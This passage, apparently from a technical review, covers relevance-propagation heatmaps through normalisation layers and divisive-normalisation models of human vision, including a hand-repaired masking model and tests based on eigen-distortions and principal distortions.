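The first test of the method used 5,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and held the divisor constant. Replacing the most relevant pixels first lowered the score fastest, random order lowered it more slowly, and starting with the least relevant pixels lowered it slowest. Switching to the Taylor formula then reduced the area from 37.10 to 35.47 with the basic rule in the other layers, and from 56.13 to 53.82 with the second rule, an improvement of about 4% in each case.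 The choice of rule for the ordinary layers made a far larger difference, about 19 points.

For ImageNet (photographs of objects) and MIT Places (scenes), the group reported only the differences between the two treatments. With stabilisers of 0.01 and 1, the Taylor formula reduced the area by 27 to 36 points on ImageNet and by 25 to 33 on MIT Places. With a stabiliser of 100, it increased the area by 8.47 and 5.34 points respectively, so a test of only that value would have favoured ignoring the neighbours. The group attributes this to a large stabiliser smoothing out small contributions. With the second rule, the two treatments were within two points of each other.

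The two smaller stabilisers also gave the best heatmaps overall, so the results are reasonable evidence that including the neighbours helped in these networks. They are weaker evidence for the particular shares in the formula, because the test uses only the order of the pixels, and a treatment could get every amount wrong and still do well. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, mention two more drawbacks of such tests: the damaged images may be unlike anything the network saw in training, and the results are sensitive to what replaces the original values.

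### Batch normalisation and the relative variant

Batch normalisation is easier to handle, because after training it divides by fixed numbers. Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, merged each batch normalisation layer with the neighbouring layer of weights. A convolution with weight $w$ and bias $a$, followed by a normalisation with mean $\mu$, spread $\sigma$, gain $g$ and shift $h$, is equivalent to a single convolution with weight $gw/\sigma$ and bias $h + g(a-\mu)/\sigma$. The usual LRP rules apply to the merged layer. Earlier work had often skipped the normalisation when passing relevance back.

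On CIFAR-10, merging gave a clearer contrast between object and background than skipping, especially in images with uneven backgrounds. The group judged the heatmaps only by eye. For fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, both approaches produced useless heatmaps that highlighted the whole centre of the image. Merging cannot handle divisive normalisation because the divisor changes from image to image.

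*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Nyiri and Gibaru, January 2025) addresses the other division in LRP, the one in the propagation rule itself. Its rule multiplies an input's contribution by the relevance of the unit it feeds and divides by the number of inputs, instead of by a sum that may be close to zero. This removes the need for a stabiliser, although residual networks still require a division where a skip connection rejoins the main path. However, the relevances add up to the score only up to an unknown factor, so they can be used to rank pixels but not to measure how much of the score each one accounts for. In a test on modified MNIST digits, a small convolutional network was still over 98% accurate in every class when given only the 5% of pixels with the largest relevance, positive or negative.

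This would remove the setting that reversed the 2016 results on ImageNet. But the rule is for units that apply a pointwise function to a weighted sum, so we would still have to decide separately how to treat the divisor in a DN layer.

### Layer normalisation in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, represents each patch as a list of features, and combines information across patches using attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on the image. Most of these networks also contain many layer normalisation steps, which, like divisive normalisation, divide by a quantity that depends on the image.

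Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved that gradient × input loses almost all the relevance at such a step. The fraction that gets through is

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}[x]$ is the variance of the features and $\epsilon$ is now the small constant that the layer adds to it. With a variance of 1 and a typical constant of $10^{-6}$, that is one part in a million. The reason is that doubling all the features leaves the output almost unchanged, so the positive effect of a larger numerator and the negative effect of a larger divisor cancel.

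For both plain DN and GDN, the same calculation gives $\beta_i$ divided by the whole denominator (taken before the square root in GDN). For the saturated GDN unit in the previous section, this ratio is a tenth. A DN layer therefore passes back most of the relevance when it is nearly linear and loses most of it when it normalises strongly.

Ali and colleagues solved the problem by holding the divisor constant, which had been the baseline in 2016. They tested this by starting from an empty input, adding the most relevant parts first, and measuring the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, where higher is better. On sentences from film reviews, the constant divisor raised the area from 0.847 to 0.907, while a similar fix for attention added only 0.001. On handwritten digits, the constant divisor raised the area only from 0.942 to 0.947.

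Achtibat and colleagues later derived this rule from a Taylor expansion around zero. The 2016 group had instead expanded around the actual input and reached the opposite conclusion about neighbours. For layer normalisation, expanding around the actual input leaves over 99% of the relevance in a constant term that is not attributed to any input.

The two groups also disagree about what a good explanation should contain. Binder and his co-authors saw it as an advantage of their formula that suppressing neighbours could receive relevance of the opposite sign. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, call the negative signals that reach denominators "counterproductive" and remove them. Without this correction for layer normalisation, their method's score on a deletion test fell from 71.7 to 49.9, close to the uncorrected method's 48.0. Removing the correction for attention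 as well raised the score to 61.2, so the corrections interact, and the drop does not measure the effect of the divisor alone.

Holding the divisor constant loses little useful information in layer normalisation, because the layer has no separate weight for each pair of units. In a DN layer, it would hide the effect of these pairwise weights, which is what people hope to interpret. The relevance would go back only to the unit being normalised, and the pool weights would affect the heatmap only through the activities they produce in the forward pass.

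Recent methods mostly keep the constant divisor. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, split a layer's derivative into the transformation the layer applies to the current input and the way that transformation changes with the input, and discard the second part. In the two-unit example, this removes the neighbour's −0.222. They then average over small rotations, shifts and random noise, which brings back some of the effect of a changing divisor. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats attribution as a game in which two players choose routes backwards through the network, and also holds the statistics of layer normalisation fixed.

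Failures at the divisor can be hard to notice. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) applied an existing LRP method to five transformers whose designs it did not fully cover. The relevances summed to zero in four of them and to 3.08 times the score in the fifth, but the most relevant pixel still lay inside the object in 80% to 98% of images. Heatmaps can therefore highlight the right place even when their values do not show how the score divides among the pixels.

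Their own method holds every divisor constant and stops with an error if it meets a normalisation step that has no rule. The pixel relevances added up to between 0.13 and 0.77 of the score, because the rules for the convolutions and the first layer are not exact. One open problem is MobileViT-v2, a network that normalises over the whole image at once, which makes every location depend on every other. Holding the spatial mean constant there made the heatmaps less accurate without improving conservation. The heatmaps of all the networks also depend on a setting in the rule for weighted sums, which the group concedes is "a choice the theory does not determine".

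Nishankar and colleagues also found that a common heatmap test could not distinguish good methods from bad ones. The test masks parts of the image and correlates the change in score with the relevance. Across 118 combinations of network and method, the average correlation stayed between −0.072 and 0.085, while the typical spread between images was 0.23. Masking a region barely changed these networks' predictions. The group instead compared its heatmaps with Shapley values for image segments and found rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.53 on three networks. Some disagreement is expected because Shapley values can assign negative relevance to a neighbour that acts only through the divisor, as in the two-unit example, whereas a method that treats the divisor as constant cannot.

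## A vision model fitted to image quality ratings that fails on simple patterns

A compression network learns its filters, so nobody knows beforehand what a pool weight connects. Vision scientists can avoid this by choosing the filters themselves and training only the normalisation. Martinez-Garcia, Bertalmío and Malo (*In Praise of Artifice Reloaded*, 2019) tested a model of this kind that they had fitted to people's ratings of distorted photographs. The model predicted the ratings well but got a basic fact about masking wrong, and they corrected it by hand.

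### The four stages of Model A

The original model, Model A, roughly follows the route from the eye to V1. Each of its four stages applies a linear step and then divisive normalisation.

| Stage | Linear step | What the division does | How the group set the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Brightness | measures luminance at each point | compresses high luminances | fitted to ratings |
| 2. Contrast | subtracts the local average brightness | divides by local brightness | compared pairs of distorted images |
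| 3. Contrast sensitivity | applies centre-surround filters | divides by local contrast | compared pairs of distorted images |
| 4. Frequency and orientation | applies a wavelet transform | divides by nearby wavelet responses | fitted to ratings |

A wavelet transform sorts an image into bands. Each band holds the responses of one type of filter, with a particular spatial frequency and orientation, at every position. Model A has 14 bands: three frequencies in four orientations, plus one band for the finest detail and one for the coarsest. If $y_i$ is the output of a wavelet filter, the response after normalisation is

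$$x_i = \mathrm{sign}(y_i)\,\frac{e_i}{b_i + \sum_j H_{ij}\,e_j}, \qquad e_i = |y_i|^{\gamma}$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of pool weights, $b_i$ is the semi-saturation constant and $\gamma$ is an exponent. With about 25,000 wavelet responses, $H$ has about 625 million entries, far too many to learn from a few thousand ratings. Model A sets all weights between units in different bands to zero. Within a band, the weights fall with distance along a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve, so a width and an amplitude describe them all. Earlier studies had suggested that interactions within bands matter most for predicting ratings.

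### Derivatives for reading and fitting the model

Martinez-Garcia, Cyriac and colleagues (2018), in *Derivatives and inverse of cascaded linear+nonlinear neural models*, derived the formulas that the group used to analyse and fit the cascade. For positive filter outputs, the Jacobian of one DN step is

$$\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial y_j} = \frac{\gamma\,y_j^{\gamma-1}}{D_i}\,\bigl(\delta_{ij} - x_i H_{ij}\bigr), \qquad D_i = b_i + \sum_j H_{ij}\,e_j$$

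where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same unit and 0 otherwise. As in a GDN encoder, multiplying the matrices of all the stages gives the Jacobian of the whole model. Galan, Martinez-Garcia and colleagues (2016), in *Derivatives and Inverse of a Linear-Nonlinear Multi-Layer Spatial Vision Model*, treat each row of that Jacobian as one unit's receptive field for a particular image.

The formula shows how a background changes a receptive field. A busier background raises $D_i$, which lowers the unit's sensitivity. The term $x_i H_{ij}$ subtracts the neighbours' filters from the unit's own, and subtracts more when the unit responds strongly. If $\gamma$ is 1, the pool weights alone fix the mixture of neighbouring filters, and the image affects only how much of it is subtracted. The fitted exponent was 0.65, so the image changes the mixture too. With equal pool weights, a neighbour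 whose filter output is 0.01 counts five times as much in the mixture as one whose output is 1.

Fitting requires the derivatives with respect to the parameters:

$$\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial b_i} = -\frac{e_i}{D_i^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial x_i}{\partial H_{ij}} = -\frac{e_i\,e_j}{D_i^2}$$

A pool weight affects a response only when the two units it connects are both active. Ratings can help determine the weight only if the database contains images that activate both units, and if changing the weight would alter the predicted distances between images.

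The group adjusted the first and fourth stages together to maximise the Pearson correlation between the model's distances and the ratings in TID2008. They fitted 45 parameters: a width, an amplitude and a constant for each band, and three numbers that apply to a whole stage. Each training step used regions from only 48 of the rated images. The correlation over the whole database reached 0.84 (counting agreement as positive), and Model A clearly outperformed the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard measure of image quality. Fitting all 25,000 constants separately raised the correlation further, but Martinez-Garcia, Bertalmío and Malo kept the simpler version for their test.

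### A brightness stage that became almost linear

People's perception of brightness is strongly nonlinear and adapts to the surrounding light. The first stage can represent this with the formula

$$x_k = \kappa\,\frac{b + \beta\bar e + 1}{b + \beta\bar e + e_k}\;e_k$$

where $e_k$ is the luminance at point $k$, scaled to a maximum of 1 and raised to a power, $\bar e$ is the average over the image and $\kappa$ is the maximum brightness. The number $\beta$ acts as a pool weight, since it sets how strongly the image's average luminance suppresses each point.

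The fitted $\beta$ was very high. In this model, a large pool weight means weak normalisation because the term containing $\beta$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator. When that term is large, the fraction is close to 1 and the stage does almost nothing, whereas a large pool weight would normally suggest strong normalisation. Suppose $b$ is negligible and $e_k$ is 0.1. If $\beta\bar e$ is 0.1, the brightness is 55% of the maximum, so the stage is strongly compressive. If $\beta\bar e$ is 10, the brightness is 11% of the maximum, so the response is nearly proportional to $e_k$.

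The correlation with the ratings rose throughout, even as the stage lost the nonlinearity it was supposed to represent. Martinez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that the photographs covered too narrow a range of luminance to require a stronger nonlinearity, given what the other stages could do. PerceptNet, a deep network with a sequence of stages like this model's, later lost biological meaning in a similar way.

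### The wrong kind of masking

To test masking, the group made a low-frequency vertical pattern and a high-frequency horizontal pattern. They placed each on backgrounds of low or high frequency, with three orientations and four contrasts, and gradually raised the pattern's contrast. For each combination, they plotted the change in response of the fourth-stage units tuned to the pattern.

Much of the model's behaviour was correct. Its responses grew with contrast and then levelled off, the low-frequency pattern produced larger responses than the high-frequency one, and stronger backgrounds reduced the responses. A low-frequency background also suppressed responses to the low-frequency pattern more than a high-frequency background did.

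The high-frequency pattern should have shown the reverse, with the high-frequency background suppressing the response more, but in Model A both backgrounds reduced it by the same amount. People can see the expected difference themselves, as the high-frequency pattern is plainly easier to see on the low-frequency background. Recordings from V1 cells also show that suppression depends on how similar the pattern and background are.

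The fourth stage's pool weights do not reveal this fault. All the weights between bands are zero, so a reader would conclude that coarse patterns cannot suppress fine ones there. The suppression probably comes from the third stage, which divides by local contrast regardless of frequency, or from coarse patterns that leak into the filters for fine detail. The high-frequency background should have added suppression within its own band, but large semi-saturation constants can make this too weak to notice.

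### Why the first repairs broke the model

The obvious remedy was to let bands suppress each other. Vision scientists often use pool weights that fall off as Gaussians in position, frequency and orientation. The group added these to Model A, with typical widths of one octave (a factor of two) in frequency and 30 degrees in orientation, and kept its constants and amplitudes. As before, this "naive" version predicted the ratings but failed on the high-frequency pattern.

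Malo, Esteve-Taboada and Bertalmío (2019), in *Divisive Normalization from Wilson-Cowan Dynamics*, give two reasons why the standard weights overstate the effect of coarse patterns. Low-frequency filters respond much more strongly to images than high-frequency ones. Coarse bands also have fewer units, so each weight has to be larger for the weights in a neighbourhood to sum to one. The group therefore needed to reduce the influence of the low-frequency bands and use smaller semi-saturation constants, since changing the pool weights has little effect when a large constant dominates the denominator.

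Smaller constants created a new problem. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for one high-frequency unit whose constant falls from 9 to 1. The unit has a weight of 1 on itself, and its usual activity $e$ is 1. The last column also includes the output scaling that the group eventually adopted.

| | Constant of 9 | Constant of 1 | Constant of 1, output rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response at usual activity | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
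| Response when a background adds 1 to the pool | 0.091 | 0.33 | 0.067 |
| Reduction caused by the background | 9% | 33% | 33% |
| Response at three times the usual activity | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

Lowering the constant makes masking stronger, but it also makes the unit's usual response five times as large. If a typical low-frequency unit responds at 0.5, the high-frequency unit's response rises from 0.1 to 0.5, matching it. The predicted distance between two images combines the differences in all the bands, so fine distortions would then count far too much. People are less sensitive to fine patterns, and a model that loses this property agrees less well with their ratings. Each attempt to correct the masking in Model A therefore risked upsetting the balance between bands.

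### The repair in Model B

Model B adds a fixed factor, in brackets, to each unit's response:

$$x_i = \mathrm{sign}(y_i)\left[\kappa_i\,\frac{b_i + \sum_j H_{ij}\,e_j^{*}}{e_i^{*}}\right]\frac{e_i}{b_i + \sum_j H_{ij}\,e_j}$$

The reference activity $e^{*}$ is the average input to the stage for natural images. When the input equals the reference, the output reduces to $\kappa_i$, whatever the constants and pool weights are. The group set $\kappa_i$ to Model A's average response in each band, so they could change the strength of masking without changing the usual balance between bands.

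The pool weights took the form

$$H_{ij} = c_i\,G_{ij}\,w_j$$

where $G_{ij}$ is the product of the Gaussian curves, $c_i$ scales all the suppression that unit $i$ receives, and $w_j$ scales all the suppression that unit $j$ causes. Working by hand, the group lowered the semi-saturation constants, especially in the high-frequency bands. They raised $c$ for high frequencies and lowered it for low ones, and did the same with $w$. The high-frequency background then suppressed the high-frequency pattern more than the low-frequency background did. The curves for the low-frequency pattern, which were already right, hardly changed.

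The formula also allowed a separate adjustment for every pair of bands, but the group did not need it. In a footnote to an earlier version of the paper, Martinez-Garcia, Bertalmío and Malo (2018) attribute the repair mainly to $w$. But reducing the influence of one band on another requires weights between them, so adding $w$ alone would not have been enough for Model A. If weights exist only within bands, $c$ and $w$ merge into one amplitude per band, which Model A already had.

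As with GDN, the weights also depend on how strongly the filters respond. The group concludes that modellers should not combine standard filters with standard pool weights, because the weights have to compensate for the strength of the filters' responses.

### A possible origin for the hand-made weights

The row and column weights began as a practical fix. Malo and Bertalmio (2018), in *Appropriate kernels for Divisive Normalization explained by Wilson-Cowan equations*, looked for a reason why they might be necessary. The Wilson-Cowan equations describe how the activity of a group of neurons changes over time:

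$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = e_i - \alpha_i x_i - \sum_j W_{ij}\,f(x_j)$$

The input $e_i$ drives the unit, its activity decays at the rate $\alpha_i$, and its neighbours inhibit it by subtraction through fixed connections $W$. The function $f$ levels off at high activity. Malo and Bertalmio assumed that DN describes the state in which the activity has stopped changing. They replaced $f$ with a straight line and kept only the first terms of an expansion, which gave

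$$H_{ij} = \frac{k_i}{x_i}\,W_{ij}\,\frac{k_j}{b_j}$$

where $k_i$ sets the overall scale of the unit's output. This has the same structure as the repaired weights, with one factor for each row and one for each column. For an example photograph, both factors were larger at high frequencies, like the ones the group had chosen by hand. Malo and colleagues later checked that the Wilson-Cowan network settles on the DN response and returns to it after small disturbances.

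In this account, the pool weights change from image to image rather than being fixed connections, because their formula includes the response $x_i$. If a unit's response doubles while its other parameters stay the same, every weight in its row halves. A single trained matrix can therefore only approximate these weights. The derivation offers a plausible mechanism for the repair, but it relies on approximations and assumes that both models describe the same responses. It is not evidence that the visual cortex works this way.

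### What the ratings could and could not determine

Martinez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that good agreement with ratings does not show that a model's parameters are correct. Their best evidence comes from comparing the naive and repaired versions of Model B. These had very different constants and pool weights, and only one masked the high-frequency pattern correctly, but their correlations with the ratings did not differ significantly. Part of this agreement was built in, because both versions took their output scale from Model A. The ratings seem to depend much more on the balance between bands than on the details of suppression.

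The group blames the failure mainly on the TID2008 database. Some of its distortions, such as JPEG errors, are harder to see in busy regions and so involve masking. However, the database has no systematic examples of one frequency masking another, and a model can score well on it without predicting this effect correctly.

The experiment does not isolate this cause. Model A could not learn weights between bands because its formula set them to zero. The group published the derivatives for fitting Model B but did not fit it to the ratings, so we don't know whether training would have found suitable weights. Model A's training may also have been too short. The 2019 paper describes the model's parameters as the best possible fit, but in the paper on derivatives, Martinez-Garcia and colleagues call them a first approximation and say the fit needed more iterations.

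### The argument for artificial patterns

At a 2011 machine learning workshop, participants dismissed predicting perceived image differences as a trivial regression problem, since databases of rated images were available for training. Martinez-Garcia and colleagues accept that regression may be enough if the only goal is to predict ratings. They object to treating the result as a model of vision, because a model of vision should also reproduce behaviour outside the database.

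Photographs are poor for finding such faults because they activate many bands at once, so a wrong distance could come from any stage. The group's artificial patterns each activate mainly one band, so a wrong curve points to a particular set of units and the parameters that affect them. The neuroscientists Rust and Movshon made a related argument in 2005, that the complexity of natural images makes vision experiments hard to interpret.

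Object recognition researchers have met a similar problem. Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008), in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, found that a simple model of V1 they expected to do badly outperformed leading recognition systems on a standard test with natural photographs. They then designed a simpler test that better covered the ways real objects vary.

Martinez-Garcia and colleagues propose alternating between large photograph databases, which can establish the main trends, and controlled patterns, which can correct specific behaviour. More specialised databases could also help. For instance, photographs with a high range of luminance would test the brightness stage more severely. The training goal matters too. The group cites models that developed masking between frequencies when trained on natural images to preserve information or reduce errors, without ratings.

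### How much the readable formula helped

The group also concludes that an interpretable formula made the fault easy to find and fix. The repair largely supports this, because each adjustment followed from the meaning of a parameter. The group knew which units responded to fine patterns, which columns of the matrix represented suppression by coarse ones, and why large constants would hide any change in the weights.

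Much of that meaning came from the fixed wavelet filters, though. A GDN layer has a similar equation, but its users would first have to work out what each channel detects. Even with known filters, the effects of changing a parameter were not obvious, since the standard Gaussian weights failed and lowering the constants upset the balance between bands. The group says a similar repair would be harder, or even impossible, in a model without interpretable parameters, but they did not try one. Artificial patterns can expose a masking error in any network, and a researcher could add them to its training data without understanding its weights.

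The group also judged the repair only by the shape of the curves. They did not measure how much contrast people need to see each pattern on each background, so Model B has the right order of suppression, but the amounts may be wrong. They describe their search as a demonstration and do not claim to have found the best parameters.

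## Testing models by the distortions they predict people will see

Martinez-Garcia and colleagues chose their test patterns by hand, because they knew which masking effect to look for. Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017), in *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, used each model to generate its own test patterns. For a given photograph, they computed the changes that the model predicted would be easiest and hardest to see, and measured how strong each had to be for people to notice it. The method needs only a model's responses and their derivatives, so it works even if nobody can interpret the parameters.

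### From derivatives to visible changes

Suppose a model turns a photograph $x$ into a list of responses $f(x)$. A small distortion has a direction $u$, which is a pattern of pixel changes scaled to length 1, and an amplitude $\alpha$. The Jacobian $J$ converts it into a change in the responses, $\alpha Ju$. If every response also carries random noise of the same size, an observer who sees only the responses can detect the distortion once this change is large enough compared with the noise. The squared length of the change, for an amplitude of 1, is

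$$u^T F u, \qquad F = J^T J$$

The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely noisy responses distinguish an image from slightly altered versions of it. *A Metric for Three-Dimensional Color Discrimination Derived from V1 Population Fisher Information* (2026) uses the same quantity to predict which colours people can tell apart.

An eigenvector of $F$ is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the amount of stretching. Along an eigenvector, the lowest possible detection threshold is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. The model therefore predicts that the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the most visible distortion and the one with the smallest eigenvalue is the least visible. Berardino and his co-authors call these two distortions eigen-distortions.

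A DN layer with two units shows what division does to them. Let the drives be two pixel values, 2 and 5, and let the constant and all the pool weights be 1. Then

$$J = \frac{1}{64}\begin{pmatrix} 6 & -2 \\ -5 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad F = \frac{1}{4096}\begin{pmatrix} 61 & -27 \\ -27 & 13 \end{pmatrix}$$

The most visible change, (0.91, −0.41), raises one pixel and lowers the other. The least visible, (0.41, 0.91), raises both in roughly the 2:5 proportion they already have, so the divisor also grows and cancels most of the increase. The eigenvalues are 73.1/4,096 and 0.875/4,096. The predicted threshold for the second change is therefore $\sqrt{73.1/0.875}$ times the threshold for the first, or about 9.1 times. Without the division, the two changes would be equally visible.

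The photographs in the experiment had 386 × 512 pixels, so $F$ would have about 39 billion entries. The group avoided storing it by using power iteration. They started with random noise, then repeatedly multiplied it by $F$ and rescaled the result to length 1. Each multiplication stretches the part of the pattern that lies along the top eigenvector more than any other part, until only that part remains. In the two-pixel example, if we start from (1, 1), the second entry is −0.41 times the first after one multiplication and −0.449 times after two, which is correct to three decimal places.

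To find the least visible distortion, they subtracted the largest eigenvalue from every diagonal entry of $F$ and ran the procedure again. This shifts every eigenvalue down so that the largest becomes zero and the smallest ends up furthest from zero. The iteration then converges on the eigenvector of $F$ with the smallest eigenvalue.

### Measuring what people see

The group computed eigen-distortions for six photographs from the Kodak set. In each trial, an observer saw the original and a distorted version for one second each, in random order, and chose the one that looked more distorted. The threshold, estimated from 120 trials at varying amplitudes, was the amplitude at which the observer would choose correctly 75% of the time.

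A model's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two thresholds, averaged over observers and images:

$$D = \text{average of } \ln\frac{T_{\text{least}}}{T_{\text{most}}}$$

The score is 2.3 if people can see the distortion predicted to be least visible only at ten times the amplitude they need for the one predicted to be most visible. A model with the same sensitivities as people would find the two distortions that differ most in visibility to them, and would get the highest possible score. The baseline was squared pixel error, which treats all distortions of equal amplitude alike and should score about zero.

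### Six models with similar ratings

The group's main model imitates the LGN. It has an "on" channel and an "off" channel, whose centre-surround filters have opposite signs. Each channel divides its filter output $y$ twice, a process that physiologists call gain control:

$$v = \frac{y}{1 + k_L L}, \qquad z = \frac{v}{1 + k_C C}$$

Here $L$ is the local luminance and $C$ is the local contrast, computed as the square root of a weighted average of $v^2$. As in Model A, the weights in each average follow a Gaussian curve. Each average has one width and one strength ($k_L$ or $k_C$), and the filter has two widths, so each channel has six parameters. After the divisions, the model applies a smooth version of the ReLU.

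*Hierarchically Normalized Models of Visual Distortion Sensitivity* (Berardino, 2018) details this On-Off model and three reduced versions with a single channel. LGG keeps both divisions, LG keeps only the division by luminance, and LN has neither.

The group compared these models with two standard networks. One was a four-layer convolutional network (CNN) with batch normalisation, which becomes a fixed scale and shift after training. The other, VGG-IQA, used VGG16, a deep network trained to recognise objects. The group kept VGG16's filters fixed and trained only 13 weights, which combine the differences between two images across its layers.

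All six models learned from 900 pairs of images in TID2008. The table gives the size of their correlations with the ratings of 800 other pairs.

| Model | Parameters fitted to ratings | Divisions that depend on the image | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN | 2 | none | 0.66 |
| LG | 4 | luminance | 0.74 |
| LGG | 6 | luminance and contrast | 0.83 |
| On-Off | 12 | luminance and contrast, in two channels | 0.82 |
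| CNN | 436,908 | none | 0.86 |
| VGG-IQA | 13 | none | 0.84 |

The CNN did slightly better than the other models by this measure. But when the models were scored using the thresholds of 19 observers, LG, LGG and On-Off all did significantly better than the CNN and VGG-IQA. The reversal was most striking for LG, whose correlation with the ratings was well below that of those two models.

Berardino's explanation is that the 800 test pairs contain the same kinds of distortion as the 900 training pairs. Engineers chose those distortions because they are common in image processing, and they cover only a small fraction of the ways an image can change. Eigen-distortions can fall anywhere among the possible changes, so they can expose errors that tests on the database miss.

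*Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) found a similar pattern with faces. Six VGG16 networks, trained on different tasks and datasets, were almost equally good at predicting people's judgements of how different two faces looked. But on faces designed to make the networks disagree, one network matched people's judgements significantly better than the other five.

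Berardino and colleagues also tested six individual layers of the original VGG16 on ten observers. Some early layers did moderately well, somewhat better than the CNN trained on ratings, but all six scored below the three models with gain control. The later layers did worse. Their "most visible" distortions became easier to see with depth, but so did most of their "least visible" ones, which means the deeper layers were insensitive to changes that people notice. Training for object recognition may have taught the network to ignore such changes. The architecture also contributes in the last layer tested, which has fewer outputs than the image has pixels, so some changes to the image must leave those outputs unaffected.

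### Gain control or few parameters?

The models with gain control were also very small, so their success could come from having few parameters and so overfitting less. The reduced versions show that, within this family, having few parameters was not enough. LN has the fewest parameters, yet it scored below the other LGN models on both tests. Adding one division and two parameters raised its correlation from 0.66 to 0.74, and adding a second division raised it to 0.83. Adding components also improved the threshold scores.

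VGG-IQA supports the same conclusion, since it had only one more fitted parameter than On-Off. But this comparison is weaker, because those 13 weights were added to a network with millions of weights learned from object recognition.

The design leaves out two informative models. A CNN with gain control would show whether division also helps a network with hundreds of thousands of free weights. A small model with a second filter in place of the division would show whether any extra processing stage would have done as well. The reduced versions also differ in more than their missing parts, because the group fitted each one separately. For example, the width of the filter's centre was 0.53 pixels in LN and 1.96 in LG.

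The 2017 paper gives much of the credit to structure in general, and describes the biological constraints as "a powerful regularizer", meaning they prevent a model from fitting accidents of the training data. In his thesis, Berardino argues more specifically that divisive normalisation is integral to capturing human sensitivity. The results support this for models of the early visual system, but they don't show how much a large network would gain from adding division.

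### Further checks on the gain-control models

To score highly, a model must find the right directions, but it need not accurately predict the threshold ratio, which is computed from its eigenvalues. Berardino found that no model predicted its ratio perfectly, though LGG came closest. Both LGG and On-Off predicted smaller ratios than those measured in people, even though their measured ratios were the largest. In VGG16, the predicted ratios grew with depth while the measured ones shrank.

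He also used each model as an observer of all the other models' distortions, which tests it on many directions that it did not generate. At a fixed small amplitude, the distances computed by LG, LGG and On-Off correlated best with human thresholds. The third layer of VGG16 came next, with a noticeably lower correlation. Over the full range of amplitudes, On-Off best explained people's answers. This makes it unlikely that the gain-control models did well only because of the particular distortions they generated.

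Real neurons are noisier when they respond more strongly, so Berardino also repeated the calculation with Poisson noise, whose variance equals the mean response. The eigen-distortions of On-Off hardly changed, while those of VGG16's third layer changed substantially and looked like worse predictions. Division evens out the responses of different units, so their noise levels stay similar under either assumption.

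On-Off did less well with changes that occur in real scenes. In a preliminary experiment with ten observers and four sets of images, it explained responses to changes in an object's reflectance and to sideways camera movement better than pixel error did. It was no better than pixel error for object rotation, and worse for camera zoom. Berardino attributes this mostly to the model being too sensitive to small shifts in position, and suggests adding a model of V1 cells that tolerate such shifts.

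### What thresholds reveal about the inside of a model

*Comparing neural models using their perceptual discriminability predictions* (Zhou, Chun and colleagues, 2024) points out that different internal representations can generate identical predictions about perception. Even a perfect match to human thresholds may therefore not identify the internal representation. Berardino's thesis gives a simple example. A model that outputs unchanged pixel values with Poisson noise has the same Fisher information as one that outputs twice the square root of each pixel value with constant Gaussian noise, so no threshold experiment of this kind could distinguish them.

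Mixing the outputs gives an even plainer case. In the two-pixel example, replace the responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with $(y_1+y_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(y_2-y_1)/\sqrt{2}$. This is a rotation, so if $Q$ is its matrix, $Q^TQ$ is the identity and

$$(QJ)^T(QJ) = J^TQ^TQJ = J^TJ$$

The distances between images also stay the same, so the new model has the same correlation with ratings and the same score $D$. With thousands of units, a rotation could mix every response with all the others, so that no output corresponds to a type of cell.

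On-Off is interpretable because its designers specified the role of each part before training. Removing gain control and refitting the model made its predictions worse, which is evidence that this component matters, but the fitted values still need careful interpretation. The luminance pool in LGG has a fitted width of 171 pixels, although the thesis describes filters only 31 pixels wide. Over that window the Gaussian curve is practically flat, falling by less than 1% from the centre to the corners. A much larger width would look just as flat, and $k_L$ could compensate for any change in the total weight. The fitted width is therefore evidence that the model averages over the whole window, not that its pool has a radius of 171 pixels.

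The strengths also depend on the rest of the model. The fitted value of $k_L$ is 14.95 in LG but 2.94 in LGG, where a second division does part of the normalisation. Even in a model with six parameters, a reader cannot treat one value in isolation as a measurement of the visual system.

### Comparing several models with two distortions

Eigen-distortions are an inefficient way to compare models, because two models can agree about the most and least visible changes and disagree about everything in between. Zhou and colleagues instead looked for the distortions on which two models differ most, by maximising the ratio of the models' predicted thresholds in each direction. They estimate that measuring a person's full set of thresholds around one image of 100 × 100 pixels would take about 10,000 hours, whereas with their method an observer only has to say which of two distortions is more noticeable.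 In a small test of two networks with 200 handwritten digits, two participants' choices favoured the same network, for 78% and 80% of the images.

Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*, extended this to any number of models. If $d_n(u)$ is model $n$'s sensitivity to distortion $u$, the square root of $u^TF_nu$, they choose the pair $u$ and $v$ that maximises the variance across models of

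$$\ln\frac{d_n(u)}{d_n(v)}$$

These two principal distortions spread the models out as far as possible along a single scale, on which researchers can also place a human observer. The original method needs two distortions per model, or 32 for 16 models. With principal distortions, researchers could test one pair, discard the half of the models furthest from people, and repeat with a new pair. Four rounds would narrow 16 models to one using eight distortions.

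The group applied the method to the four LGN models with their 2017 parameters. For each model, they scaled the two distortions until the model was equally sensitive to both. If the model is right, both should look equally strong to people. For On-Off and LN, both distortions were visible. For LG, one was obvious and the other invisible, and for LGG it was the other way round.

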